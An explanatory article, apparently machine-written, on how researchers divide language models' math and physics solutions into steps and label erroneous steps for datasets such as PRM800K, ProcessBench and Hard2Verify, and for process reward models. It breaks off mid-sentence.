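# Defining and annotating an erroneous reasoning step

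## Step labels and the datasets built from them

A language model given a mathematics or physics problem usually writes out its working before it states an answer. The solution is all of this text, from the first line to the final answer or, for a proof, to the end of the argument. To check a solution closely, researchers split it into consecutive pieces called steps, often at line breaks, and have a person or a second model judge each one. This judgment is called the step label. In the simplest scheme, each step is labeled either correct or incorrect.

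Step labels show where a solution went wrong, but they are slow and expensive to produce because they need a reader who can follow the mathematics. Checking only the final answer is far cheaper, since a program can compare it with the answer key. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training models: outcome-based feedback, which rewards only the final result, and process-based feedback, which rewards the individual steps.

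### One labelled solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels. Human annotators labelled each step positive (+1) if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral (0) if it was acceptable but made no progress, or negative (−1) if it was wrong or unreasonable.

One PRM800K problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The standard method is to factor both numbers into primes and take the lower power of each prime they share. Since 200,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁵, and 20! contains 2¹⁸ and 5⁴, the answer is 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000. The model's solution had sixteen steps.

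| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the aim: the largest whole number that divides both | 0 |
| 2 | States the plan: factor both numbers into primes | 0 |
| 3 | 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 |
| 4–16 | Factors 20!, compares the powers, answers 320,000 | none |

The annotator gave the first two steps zeros because they only restate the task. In the third, 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000, so the first equality is false, though the second is correct. The annotator stopped there, as the rules for most of PRM800K required. The model went on to factor 20! correctly, and those steps have no label. It then correctly took the lower power of each prime, but it used 2⁹ instead of 2⁶, so its answer, which should be a factor of 200,000, is larger than 200,000.

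An answer check would have failed this solution too, but the label also shows that the solution first went wrong in step 3 and that the two earlier steps were acceptable. The annotator also rated four alternative third steps from the model. One repeated the false factorization and got −1, and the other three got 0. The whole annotation took a little over four and a half minutes.

### Errors behind correct answers

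A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In one of the word problems that Uesato and colleagues used, a baker wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, which makes 65, so he falls 55 short. The model wrongly added the sales up to 55 and subtracted that from 120 to get 65. It then mistook 65 for the number sold and subtracted again, so the two mistakes cancelled and it answered 55. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several other ways an error can leave the final answer correct. A model may compute x = −5 instead of 5 when the question is about |x|. It may divide by x without checking that x is not zero, in a problem where x turns out to be 2. Or it may give the right value after a run of confused steps that do not support it.

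*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many solutions with a correct final answer still contain an error. Experts looked for the earliest error in each of a set of solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models to problems from four public collections. The share of correct-answer solutions with an error was 3.5% (7 of 200) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 18.8% (94 of 500) on MATH, which consists of competition problems. On the two Olympiad-level collections, it was 32.2% (161 of 500) for OlympiadBench and 51.8% (259 of 500) for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four.

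These figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, judged by a fairly strict standard under which a missing justification can count as an error. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they sent for annotation, mostly because the experts could not agree, and it is hard to know whether this raised or lowered the rates.

The best figure for more recent models comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. Of 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Most of these errors did little harm. Eight were either part of an approach the model abandoned or slips it corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small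 to change the answer. Only two of the 24 left the answer without a valid argument. One of those two was for a question about which way a violin's resonance frequency moves when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but for a different reason.

So 16% of the solutions had a false step somewhere, and a little over 1% had an argument that failed. The gap is a reason not to read any of these percentages as the share of correct answers that models reached by luck. Comparing the 16% with the 51.8% also doesn't measure progress, since the subjects differ and Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted justification as an error.

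Models score lower when the whole proof must be correct as well as the final answer. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), former Olympiad contestants and finalists graded whole proofs, including some for problems that also have a checkable final answer. On those problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with proofs counted was only 8% lower than its final-answer accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 scored almost 30% lower. Older models did much worse on harder problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an expert review of 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was correct, the whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time for o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and 0% for DeepSeek R1.

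Step labels may also miss bad solutions in which a model reaches the answer by guessing, numerical search or a similar shortcut instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that, across recent models, such solutions made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that earned credit. In their main example, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Every step can be true, and the match proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorization, so the objection here is to the method. Shortcut rates therefore measure something different from rates of wrong steps.

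Many problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of labelled solutions built around this case. Of its items, 78.5% are open-ended, so a checker can judge them only by their steps.

### What evaluators do with step labels

Human annotators cannot read every solution a model produces in training or in use, so researchers use step labels to build and test evaluators, models that judge solutions. Two kinds of evaluator are common.

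A process reward model (PRM) learns from the labels directly. It reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, and outputs a probability that the step is correct. Training adjusts the model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible under its predictions. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

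Ten steps at 0.95 each give a solution a score of about 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.05, the score falls to about 0.03, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The PRM in use at the time gave the solution to the 20! problem a score of 0.011.

A PRM is usually used to choose the highest-scoring of many solutions to one problem. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems this way. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per problem, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on quite different sets of solutions, which makes them harder to compare, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where the solutions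 were the same.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers also use the name PRM for a model that estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct final answer. Labels for this purpose need no human annotator, because a program can have a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often the answer is correct. But a wrong step can still lead to a right answer, as the rates above show, and so receive a good label. Zheng and colleagues tested three PRMs built on such labels, and their average balanced F1 scores were between 26.6 and 31.5 out of 100. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. A PRM that they trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. The underlying language models differed too, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

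A critic model is a general language model prompted to check a solution and report any error in words. It needs no training on step labels, but researchers use them to check its verdicts. In one ProcessBench problem, the task is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then relies on the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Qwen, checked the solution paragraph by paragraph, found that the identity fails at 30°, and returned the number of that step, which the human annotators had also chosen. Critic models and PRMs have since become harder to distinguish, since *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a class of PRMs that write a critique before they score a step.

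### Five annotation efforts

Most of what researchers know about labelling steps by hand comes from a few projects, five of which supply the main evidence in the following sections.

| Project | Date | Material | Size | Annotators | Label scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Nov 2022 | GSM8K word problems; a DeepMind model | 1,560 solutions, 9,856 step labels | 21 people who passed a test, out of 91 | First major mistake; steps before it correct, the rest incorrect |
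| Lightman and colleagues (PRM800K) | May 2023 | MATH problems; a model based on GPT-4 | About 800,000 labels, 75,000 solutions | Paid labellers, screened on 30 questions | +1, 0 or −1 per step, mostly ending at the first −1 |
| Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) | Dec 2024 | Four collections, grade school to Olympiad; 12 open models | 3,400 solutions | Experts with doctoral-level mathematics, three to five per solution | Position of the first error, or −1 for none |
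| Pandit and colleagues (Hard2Verify) | Oct 2025 | 80 recent Olympiad-level problems; GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps | Mathematics experts, over 500 hours | Correct or incorrect for every step |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 2026 | 79 physics questions; GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 237 solutions | Physicists (174 solutions), two debating models (all), lead author as referee | Final answer right or wrong; first false step |

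One trap is the symbol −1, which marks a wrong step in PRM800K and a solution without any error in ProcessBench.

The models that produced the solutions in the two oldest projects are long out of date, and these projects now matter mainly because later annotators still use variations of their labeling schemes. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake, and both ProcessBench and the physics study kept this approach but changed the definition of a mistake. PRM800K added the neutral label. Hard2Verify used only the labels "correct" and "incorrect", but applied them to every step, including those after an error.

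The projects also differ in purpose, which affects which solutions the annotators saw. The first two were collecting training data, and a PRM learns little from easy solutions. Uesato and colleagues therefore labelled only problems on which their model's most common answer was wrong. Lightman and colleagues went further and selected solutions with wrong answers that their current PRM rated highly. In the main phase, only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer. ProcessBench, a test set, has equal numbers of right and wrong final answers by design. None of these three datasets can show how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. The two newest sets come closer, since each model wrote one solution per problem, although Pandit and colleagues then removed some badly formed ones.

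The datasets also differ in the help annotators received. Annotators for GSM8K, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify had a reference solution. PRM800K annotators had only the correct final answer, because Lightman and colleagues worried that a worked solution would bias them towards one solution method. Zheng and colleagues supplied reference solutions for ProcessBench after their experts reported hesitating over labels when they had no clear idea of how to solve an Olympiad problem.

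## What counts as one step

A written solution must be divided into steps before they can be labelled. This process is called segmentation, and for labelling purposes a step is the text between two consecutive cuts. One segmentation procedure can divide a solution into three steps, while another divides the same solution into fourteen. The choice of procedure alone can change which step is the first error and what share of the steps are correct.

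### One solution, four segmentations

Lightman and colleagues print a failed solution to an easy problem. The problem is to find the mean test score in a class of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The scores add up to 1,600 + 720 + 200 = 2,520, so the mean is 84. The model reached the right answer in 93.5% of its attempts.

The solution has fourteen sentences before the answer line. The first four explain the plan to multiply each score by the number of students who got it. The fifth correctly writes the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2, and the sixth proposes to simplify this with the distributive property. The mistake is in the seventh, which rewrites the total as 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100. This in effect turns one student's 100 into an 80 and loses 20 points. The next three sentences work this out to 2,500, and the last four divide by 30 and conclude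 that the average is 83.33.

Suppose an annotator uses the scheme of Uesato and colleagues, in which the step with the first mistake and all later ones count as incorrect. The labels then depend on the cuts:

| Segmentation | Steps | First error | Text in that step | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per step | 14 | Step 7 | Sentence 7 | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Plan; total written out; total calculated; division | 4 | Step 3 | Sentences 6–10 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
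| Total set up; total calculated; division | 3 | Step 2 | Sentences 6–10 | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Total; division | 2 | Step 1 | Sentences 1–10 | 0 of 2 (0%) |

With the finest cut, the label covers only the false equation. With the coarsest, it covers ten sentences, six of which come before the mistake. As the steps get larger, the share of correct steps rises from 43% to 50% and then falls to zero, because it depends on how many cuts fall before the mistake and how many after. The share also depends on the rule for later steps. An annotator who judged each sentence only on its own reasoning would reject just the seventh and count 13 of 14 as correct.

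For this reason, comparing the share of correct steps between datasets is risky. The share is 73.1% for PRM800K and 58% for Hard2Verify. The problems, models and labelling rules all differ, but even if they were the same, the two percentages would be based on different units.

How a solution is divided into steps also affects the overall score a PRM gives it. If a PRM gave every step of a sound solution a probability of 0.98, multiplying them would give the solution a score of 0.94 with three steps and 0.75 with fourteen. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps. Using the lowest step score instead would avoid most of this bias, but in their tests it lowered the share of problems solved by 0.6 percentage points.

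### Having the generator write separate steps

One way to get usable steps is to train the model to put each step on its own line. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues gave their base model a few worked examples, had it solve MATH training problems, and kept the solutions with a correct final answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions for a single pass. The training was meant to teach the format without teaching new mathematics.

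The resulting lines are short. In a solution to a factoring problem, one line states the Sophie Germain identity, a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² + 2b² + 2ab)(a² + 2b² − 2ab), and the next applies it to x⁴ + 4. Some lines make no mathematical claim. For example, one line in the class-average solution is a remark about being able to do the arithmetic mentally or with a calculator.

Pandit and colleagues could not fine-tune the commercial models they were studying, so they prompted each model to wrap every step of its proof in a pair of tags. This leaves the size of a step up to the model. They dropped garbled outputs and responses that consisted of a few long, dense steps, which removed 40 of the 240 solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8 of its 80 solutions, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together lost 32 of 160. The filter made the set easier to label, but as a result Hard2Verify provides little evidence about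 how well evaluators handle dense proofs.

The remaining steps are still large. Solutions average 9.3 steps, and annotators needed about 90 minutes to grade each solution, or roughly ten minutes per step. A PRM800K step, by comparison, is often one line of school algebra.

Yeadon and colleagues tried to control the size of a step through their prompt, which asked for numbered steps with "one logical operation per step" and for every unit conversion and algebraic manipulation to be explicit. Annotators then used the model's numbering unchanged. This instruction still leaves room for interpretation. The same prompt told the model to declare the given quantities and constants with their units, and a model that lists them all in step 1 has put several claims in one step, any of which could be wrong.

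All three projects assumed that the model would divide its work sensibly and that the format would not change its reasoning. The second assumption has some support, described below. The first is weaker because each model has its own habits in dividing its work, which partly determine the number of steps counted. The approach also doesn't work on existing text or with models that don't follow the format. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, object to relying on markers such as the word "Step" because the method fails for models that weren't trained to write them at every stage.

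### Cutting at line breaks and full stops

The easiest way to divide existing text into steps is to split it at punctuation. *PACR* (2025) describes a training method that tracks a model's confidence in the correct answer as its solution proceeds. It starts a new step at every newline and at every full stop followed by a space. Anyone can reproduce this rule exactly, and it works on the output of any model, but it is only accurate where the punctuation follows the argument. It keeps a decimal such as 83.33 intact because no space follows the point, but it turns the "1." at the start of a numbered list into a separate step.

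Splitting only at double line breaks, the usual choice, has a similar problem. Models tend to put a blank line before and after a displayed equation, so the split separates the equation from the words that introduce it. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a small Qwen model's solution about complex numbers. One full step is "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", and the equation it introduces is the next step. Two more lines of algebra each form a step, followed by another introduction without its equation, "Using the same logic as above, the magnitude is:".

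Models that reason at length before answering make this worse. Xiong and colleagues report that for most current open models of this kind, double line breaks produce more than 150 steps per solution, at about 30 tokens each. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes.)

Line breaks can also be too rare. When Zheng and colleagues collected solutions for ProcessBench, some were split into short, incomplete pieces, while others had long paragraphs that combined several parts of the argument. These differences came partly from each model's style and partly from chance. The researchers worried that annotators could not apply one standard to such uneven units.

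### Having a language model place the cuts

Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced every original line break with a space and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the words. In a solution about the foci of an ellipse, for example, the new version puts an equation in the same paragraph as the sentence that introduces it. It also combines the statement that the foci lie four units on either side of the centre with the coordinates that follow from it.

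A model asked to copy a text may also correct or damage it. Zheng and colleagues found changed content in fewer than 0.5% of cases and removed every solution whose final answer had changed. A change that did not affect the final answer could pass this check. It would do little harm to the labels, because the experts judged the reformatted text, but an error they found might have come from the reformatting rather than the original model.

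Reformatting makes the paragraphs more even, but a paragraph can still contain several claims. In the cos 568° problem from the previous section, a single label covers the step with the first error, which restates the goal, gives the false identity, substitutes 208° into it and simplifies the result. Evaluators can also lose track of where one paragraph ends and the next begins. QwQ-32B-Preview discussed the false identity under its heading for the preceding paragraph and placed the error "in this paragraph", but then returned the right paragraph number. If it had returned the wrong number, its answer would have counted as a miss even though it had identified the mistake.

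Xiong and colleagues went further and trained the generator to mark the divisions in its own reasoning as it writes. They first set criteria for a good unit, which they call a chunk. A chunk should serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out a self-contained calculation, and its reasoning should be unbroken. A new chunk should begin when the work enters a new phase, for example, when the model moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

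To make training data, the researchers sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems and kept up to four correct ones per problem. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then made eight attempts to divide each solution according to the rules. The researchers kept only the versions that reproduced the original text exactly, a stricter check than comparing final answers. They then fine-tuned the generator on these versions.

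| Generator | Segmentation | Steps per solution | Tokens per solution | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Double line breaks | 9.6 | 687 | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | Its own chunks | 6.0 | 714 | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Double line breaks | 9.9 | 733 | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Its own chunks | 6.8 | 768 | 73.3% |

The average step grew from a little over 70 tokens to about 115, and accuracy hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence that a model can learn to mark its steps without getting worse at solving problems, at least for small models with short solutions. Xiong and colleagues did not try the method on long reasoning, where they expected it to help most. They also trained the generator only on correct solutions, so it had no examples of how to divide faulty ones, where step boundaries matter most.

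Larger chunks also reduced the computation needed for labeling, because this project labeled each step using 16 automatic completions of the partial solution. The completions took about 14 days on eight processors for the larger generator.

The complex-number example shows that grouping lines into a coherent chunk can make an error harder to locate. The new segmentation gathers the scattered lines into one chunk about the second term, which is clearly easier to follow, but one of those lines is false. With z = x + yi, it simplifies z − i + 2 to (x + 2) + yi and loses the −i. Under the line-break segmentation, that equation was a separate step, so an annotator could have labeled it alone. In the coherent chunk, it shares a label with a correct expansion of z² + 4i − 3.

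### Cutting where the model is uncertain

A third group of methods ignores layout and meaning and uses the probabilities the model assigns as it writes. At each position, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and one of them is then chosen. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, take the probability of the chosen token as the model's confidence:

confidence at position i = p(token i | problem, all earlier tokens)

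They collect token probabilities over many solutions and set a threshold so that the lowest 2% fall below it. Each token below the threshold ends a step. A low probability is meant to mark a decision where the solution could have gone another way. The 2% figure is weakly supported. It comes from an estimate of how much human thinking is deliberate, which the paper attributes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

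In the mathematics data, only 2.7% of these cuts fell at newlines, where the model was usually very confident, and 21% fell inside mathematical expressions. In an example with 3 × (1 + 1), the model's confidence drops as it gives the value of 1 + 1, so the step ends in the middle of the calculation.

Ding and colleagues use entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the possible next tokens:

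Eₖ = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over every token x that could come at position k. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. They cut each solution at its five highest peaks, provided that these are at least ten tokens apart. In support, they cite earlier work in which the peaks often coincided with words such as "wait" and "however", where an argument tends to turn. Five cuts always make six pieces, though, whether the solution is a short calculation or runs to the limit of 2,048 tokens.

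The choice of cut points affected training. A small Qwen model trained with entropy-based pieces reached 64.4% on MATH, compared with 29.8% for pieces of equal length and 2.4% for random ones. But the same model scored 49.8% without this training, so training probably went wrong in the two low-scoring cases. The comparison doesn't show that a reader would find the entropy-based pieces more sensible.

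Both methods divide text using a model's probabilities, so a different model could divide the same text differently. They may also place no cut near a mistake that the model gave high probability. If the model that wrote the class-average solution gave its false equation high probability, the step containing that equation could start several sentences before it and end several sentences after it.

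A more basic limitation is that human annotators need a finished statement to judge, and a piece that ends halfway through an expression often can't be true or false. This does not affect Liu and colleagues, whose labels also come from automatic completions, because a program can start a completion from any position in the text.

### What makes a unit judgeable

A person can label a piece of text only if something in it could be wrong. "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" fails this test because it makes no claim. Xiong and colleagues argue that such fragments contain too little information to stand alone, but that is only part of the trouble, because their evaluator also sees the problem and all the earlier steps. The evaluator must label every chunk and is instructed to answer "Positive" for any that is free of mistakes, so a fragment with no content counts as a correct step and raises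 the share of correct steps. Annotators who have a neutral label can use that instead.

The smallest unit that passes the test is a single claim, such as "80 × 21 is 1680". Claims are easy to check, but a solution can consist of true claims that don't support each other. In the violin question from the previous section, an annotator who checked the claims one at a time could accept both the lower amplitude and the lower frequency without noticing that the second does not follow from the first.

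A better unit is one inference, meaning a conclusion together with the reason given for it. Yeadon and colleagues asked for something close to this when they told models to state what they were doing in each step and then do it. The two lines about the Sophie Germain identity would then count as one step, since recalling the identity and applying it are parts of the same inference. But how much counts as one inference depends on the reader, since a mathematician may accept at sight a factorization that a student would want written out in four lines.

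Some mistakes are omissions, so they can't be located in a single inference. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately, but proves the positive case only for whole numbers. Every inference about whole numbers may be valid, so annotators had to mark the step that concludes the positive case is proved. If a proof omitted a whole case, they had to mark its last step. To apply either rule, an annotator has to judge a complete sub-argument, even though the label goes on one step. The label then marks where the unsupported conclusion is drawn, which may be far from where the missing case belonged.

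For human annotation, one inference per step seems the best default, with a separate rule for omissions, like Hard2Verify's. Steps of this size keep a conclusion with its reason and still locate most mistakes to within a line or two. None of the segmentation methods guarantees one inference per step, although the prompt for one logical operation per step comes closest. Evaluators do not have to choose a single step size. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes SP-PRM, which scores text at several sizes from single tokens to whole responses, and GraphPRM, which represents a solution as a graph of steps that depend on one another. Unlike a division of the text into consecutive pieces, a graph can link a conclusion to a premise from many lines earlier.

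## What makes a step wrong

Any annotator would reject the equation 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ in the greatest-common-factor problem, because it is false. Steps that contain nothing false are harder to label. A solution may quote a theorem without checking its conditions, prove a claim for only some cases, or make correct calculations that do not help solve the problem. The five annotation projects wrote different rules for such steps. Programs that label steps automatically use a sixth rule, which does not depend on whether the step is true.

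### Rules for human annotators

Yeadon and colleagues used the narrowest rule, which defines the first error as the earliest numbered step that asserts something false about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. A plausible claim is not an error just because the model left out the proof. A wrong equation or an assumption that contradicts the problem counts even if it doesn't affect the answer or the model later corrects it. By contrast, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats a partial solution as valid again once it has no unresolved error.

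The physicists' instructions included an example about a body released from a height R. In step 2 the solution gives the height as 2R, and it uses 2R from then on. In step 7 it also gets a relative displacement wrong, and this second error determines the numerical answer. The annotator should still mark step 2. Yeadon and colleagues did not want annotators to work out which mistake caused the wrong answer, because they considered that judgment less reliable. Their rule can still take a lot of work to apply. To accept a claim that the model didn't prove, an annotator has to find out whether it is true, which may mean doing the proof that the model skipped.

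A rule about false statements can also miss a bad plan. Suppose a solution to the bakery problem had added the 65 crates sold to the 120 that the baker wants to sell. The equation 120 + 65 = 185 is true, but it doesn't help find how many crates are left to sell. Uesato and colleagues covered this kind of step by defining a major mistake as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the model would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. If the model had then labeled 185 as the number of crates left, the physics rule would have covered the mistake too. The two rules differ only when the model has written the sum but not yet labeled it.

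Lightman and colleagues added the condition that a step's computations must be easy to verify. To avoid a −1 in PRM800K, a step must also be appropriate in context, reasonable and correct. The instructions gave annotators about 30 seconds to verify the computations, or somewhat more if they were rusty in the subject. Annotators could use a calculator for simple arithmetic and look up a theorem with a quick web search. If they would have needed pencil and paper, or if the theorem was obscure, they had to give the step a −1 even if it was true. They also had to give a −1 to gibberish, off-topic text, references to a missing diagram, and proposals that make no sense for the problem.

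A −1 in PRM800K means that an annotator found the step unacceptable, not necessarily that the step is false. The released data include the rating but not the reason for it. A PRM trained on these labels learns to predict whether an annotator would accept a step. This is useful for producing solutions that people can follow, but less useful for checking only whether the mathematics is true.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave their experts a list of four kinds of error:

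- **Mathematical:** a wrong calculation, algebraic manipulation or use of a formula.
- **Logical:** an invalid deduction, an unwarranted assumption or other flawed reasoning.
- **Conceptual:** a misunderstanding of the problem or of a mathematical concept.
- **Completeness:** a missing condition, constraint or necessary justification that affects the solution's validity.

The list was not exhaustive, and the researchers encouraged the experts to use their own judgment for anything outside it. They did not ask what type of error each step contained because they thought classifying errors was impractical. A pilot for the physics project supports that decision. Yeadon and colleagues asked annotators for an error type, but two categories accounted for 74.5% of the 98 judgments, and the team dropped the question.

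### Steps with missing justification

The rules differ most on how much a step has to explain. Under the physics rule, a true claim needs no explanation. PRM800K requires enough explanation for a quick check. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error only if the justification was necessary and its absence affects the solution's validity. Each expert had to decide what was necessary.

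Pandit and colleagues wrote the most detailed test of a step's correctness for Hard2Verify, modeling it on Olympiad marking. A step passes only if its calculations are right and its conclusions follow from the problem and from earlier correct steps; an "unfounded logical leap" is an error. When a step uses a theorem or an earlier result, the annotator must check that all the assumptions behind that result hold and that the solution states and applies its consequence correctly.

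This test still allows steps to be brief. For example, a model may write that the second case of a proof follows by an argument similar to the first. Annotators had to check whether the earlier argument carries over and, if it did, accept the step even if it was vague. So a model may leave out an argument that the reader can recover from an earlier step, but not one that appears nowhere in the solution. These two kinds of omission must sometimes be hard to tell apart.

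Two rejected steps show how the standard works. On a problem from the 2023 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators objected that an equality at one point does not make two polynomials identical, so their coefficients need not match. On a problem from the 2024 shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 relied on Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples are spread. The annotators objected that the solution left out one branch of its case analysis, and that it should have specified the estimate it was using and its choice of n. The second objection is only about justification and would not have counted under the physics rule.

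ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. Pandit and colleagues found many verdicts like these and concluded that current evaluators are too generous. But the critic models were given a shorter definition than the annotators. The models' prompt defined a correct step as one whose content is correct and logically consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. It did not mention theorem conditions, gaps in justification or missing cases.

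The prompt may therefore explain some of the leniency. It can't explain all of it, since GPT-5 reached a balanced F1 of 85.8 on individual steps with the same wording. Yeadon and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the annotators' rules into every evaluator's prompt. This is the better design because, without those rules, a low score may mean only that the evaluator was using a different definition.

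### Missing cases

Missing cases are awkward to label because the mistake is something left out of the solution. The PRM800K instructions address this with the example x² + x = 0, whose solutions are 0 and −1.

| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0 | +1 |
| 2 | If x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0 | +1, or perhaps 0 |
| 3 | Answer: x = −1 | −1 |

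The division step passes because the line is true as written, though an annotator could also label the step 0 because it doesn't make clear what happens when x is 0. The answer fails because the solution never returns to that case.

The words "if x is not 0" determine where the error falls. Without them, step 2 would be the first error under all five human definitions, because x + 1 = 0 does not follow from x(x + 1) = 0 when x = 0.

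In this example the incomplete answer is also false, so even a rule that only covers false claims catches it. The instructions include a second version that is harder to judge, in which the model has to prove that every solution is an integer. After the division, the model writes that −1 is an integer and ends with "QED". The claim is true, because 0 is also an integer. Lightman and colleagues still wanted the "QED" step rated −1, because the proof never considers x = 0. If the model adds one sentence about that case, every line passes.

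Under the physics rule, it is unclear whether this second version contains an error. The conclusion is true and only its justification is incomplete, which suggests no error. But an annotator could treat "we are done" as a false claim about the solution's own reasoning, which would be an error.

Hard2Verify's rule for omissions, described in the previous section, gives the same result as PRM800K's for these short solutions because the incomplete conclusion comes at the end. The two can differ in longer solutions, such as a ten-step proof that uses the integer claim as an intermediate result in step 3. Under Hard2Verify's rule, annotators would mark step 3, where the solution states the incomplete result, and every later step that depends on it. PRM800K's instructions tie the check for completeness to the final line and do not specify whether a true intermediate result with a gap in its proof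 should fail earlier. An evaluator that identified step 3 as the first error could therefore be correct under one answer key but not the other, even if both groups of annotators had noticed the same gap.

Zheng and colleagues counted missing conditions as errors, but their published definition doesn't specify which step to mark when a condition is missing. They kept a solution only when three experts agreed on the position of the first error, so they may have excluded some solutions with a missing case because the experts disagreed about which step to mark.

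### Labels from sampled completions

Automatic labelling replaces the reader's judgment with a count. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced the usual method. A language model, called the completer, writes N separate completions from the end of the step in question, and a program counts the number, k, whose final answers match the answer key. There are two ways to turn this count into a label:

soft label = k / N

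hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

A step can be defined as good if the completer can still reach the right answer from it. The soft label is the share of completions from that step that reach the right answer, and the hard label records only whether any of them do.

This is close to the second half of Uesato and colleagues' rule, since both concern whether the right solution can still be reached, but the two treat repairs in opposite ways. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, a human annotator should call a step a major mistake if the only way forward is to undo it. When completions are used to judge the step, one that undoes it and then reaches the right answer counts in the step's favour.

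The greatest-common-factor problem can show how inaccurate these labels may be. The counts in this table are invented, with N = 8.

| Step | True? | k | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to factor both numbers into primes | Yes | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Writes out 20! = 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After factoring 200,000 correctly, states that 20! contains 2¹⁷ | No | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |

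The last step is false because 20! contains the factor 2¹⁸. But 200,000 contains only 2⁶, so the mistake cannot affect the greatest common factor, and nearly every completion reaches the correct answer, 40,000.

The plan in the first row is sound, but it comes before the difficult part. If the completer usually gets the factorization of 200,000 wrong, as the model in PRM800K did, most of its completions from this point will fail. The second row is true and offers a short route to the answer, which is the remainder of 40,000 left when 20! is divided by 200,000. A completer that loses track of long numbers would still fail every time. Both steps get low scores because of what the completer finds difficult, although neither step contains an error.

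*SCAN* reports that the models used for this kind of labelling both underestimate and overestimate the correctness of steps in practice. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that the labels are highly sensitive to the choice of completer, and it traces some of the overestimates to completions that correct a mistake. A completer that is better at correcting mistakes will therefore label more false steps as good.

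The number of completions matters too, especially for the hard label. If each completion has probability p of reaching the right answer, the probability that a step gets a hard label of 1 is

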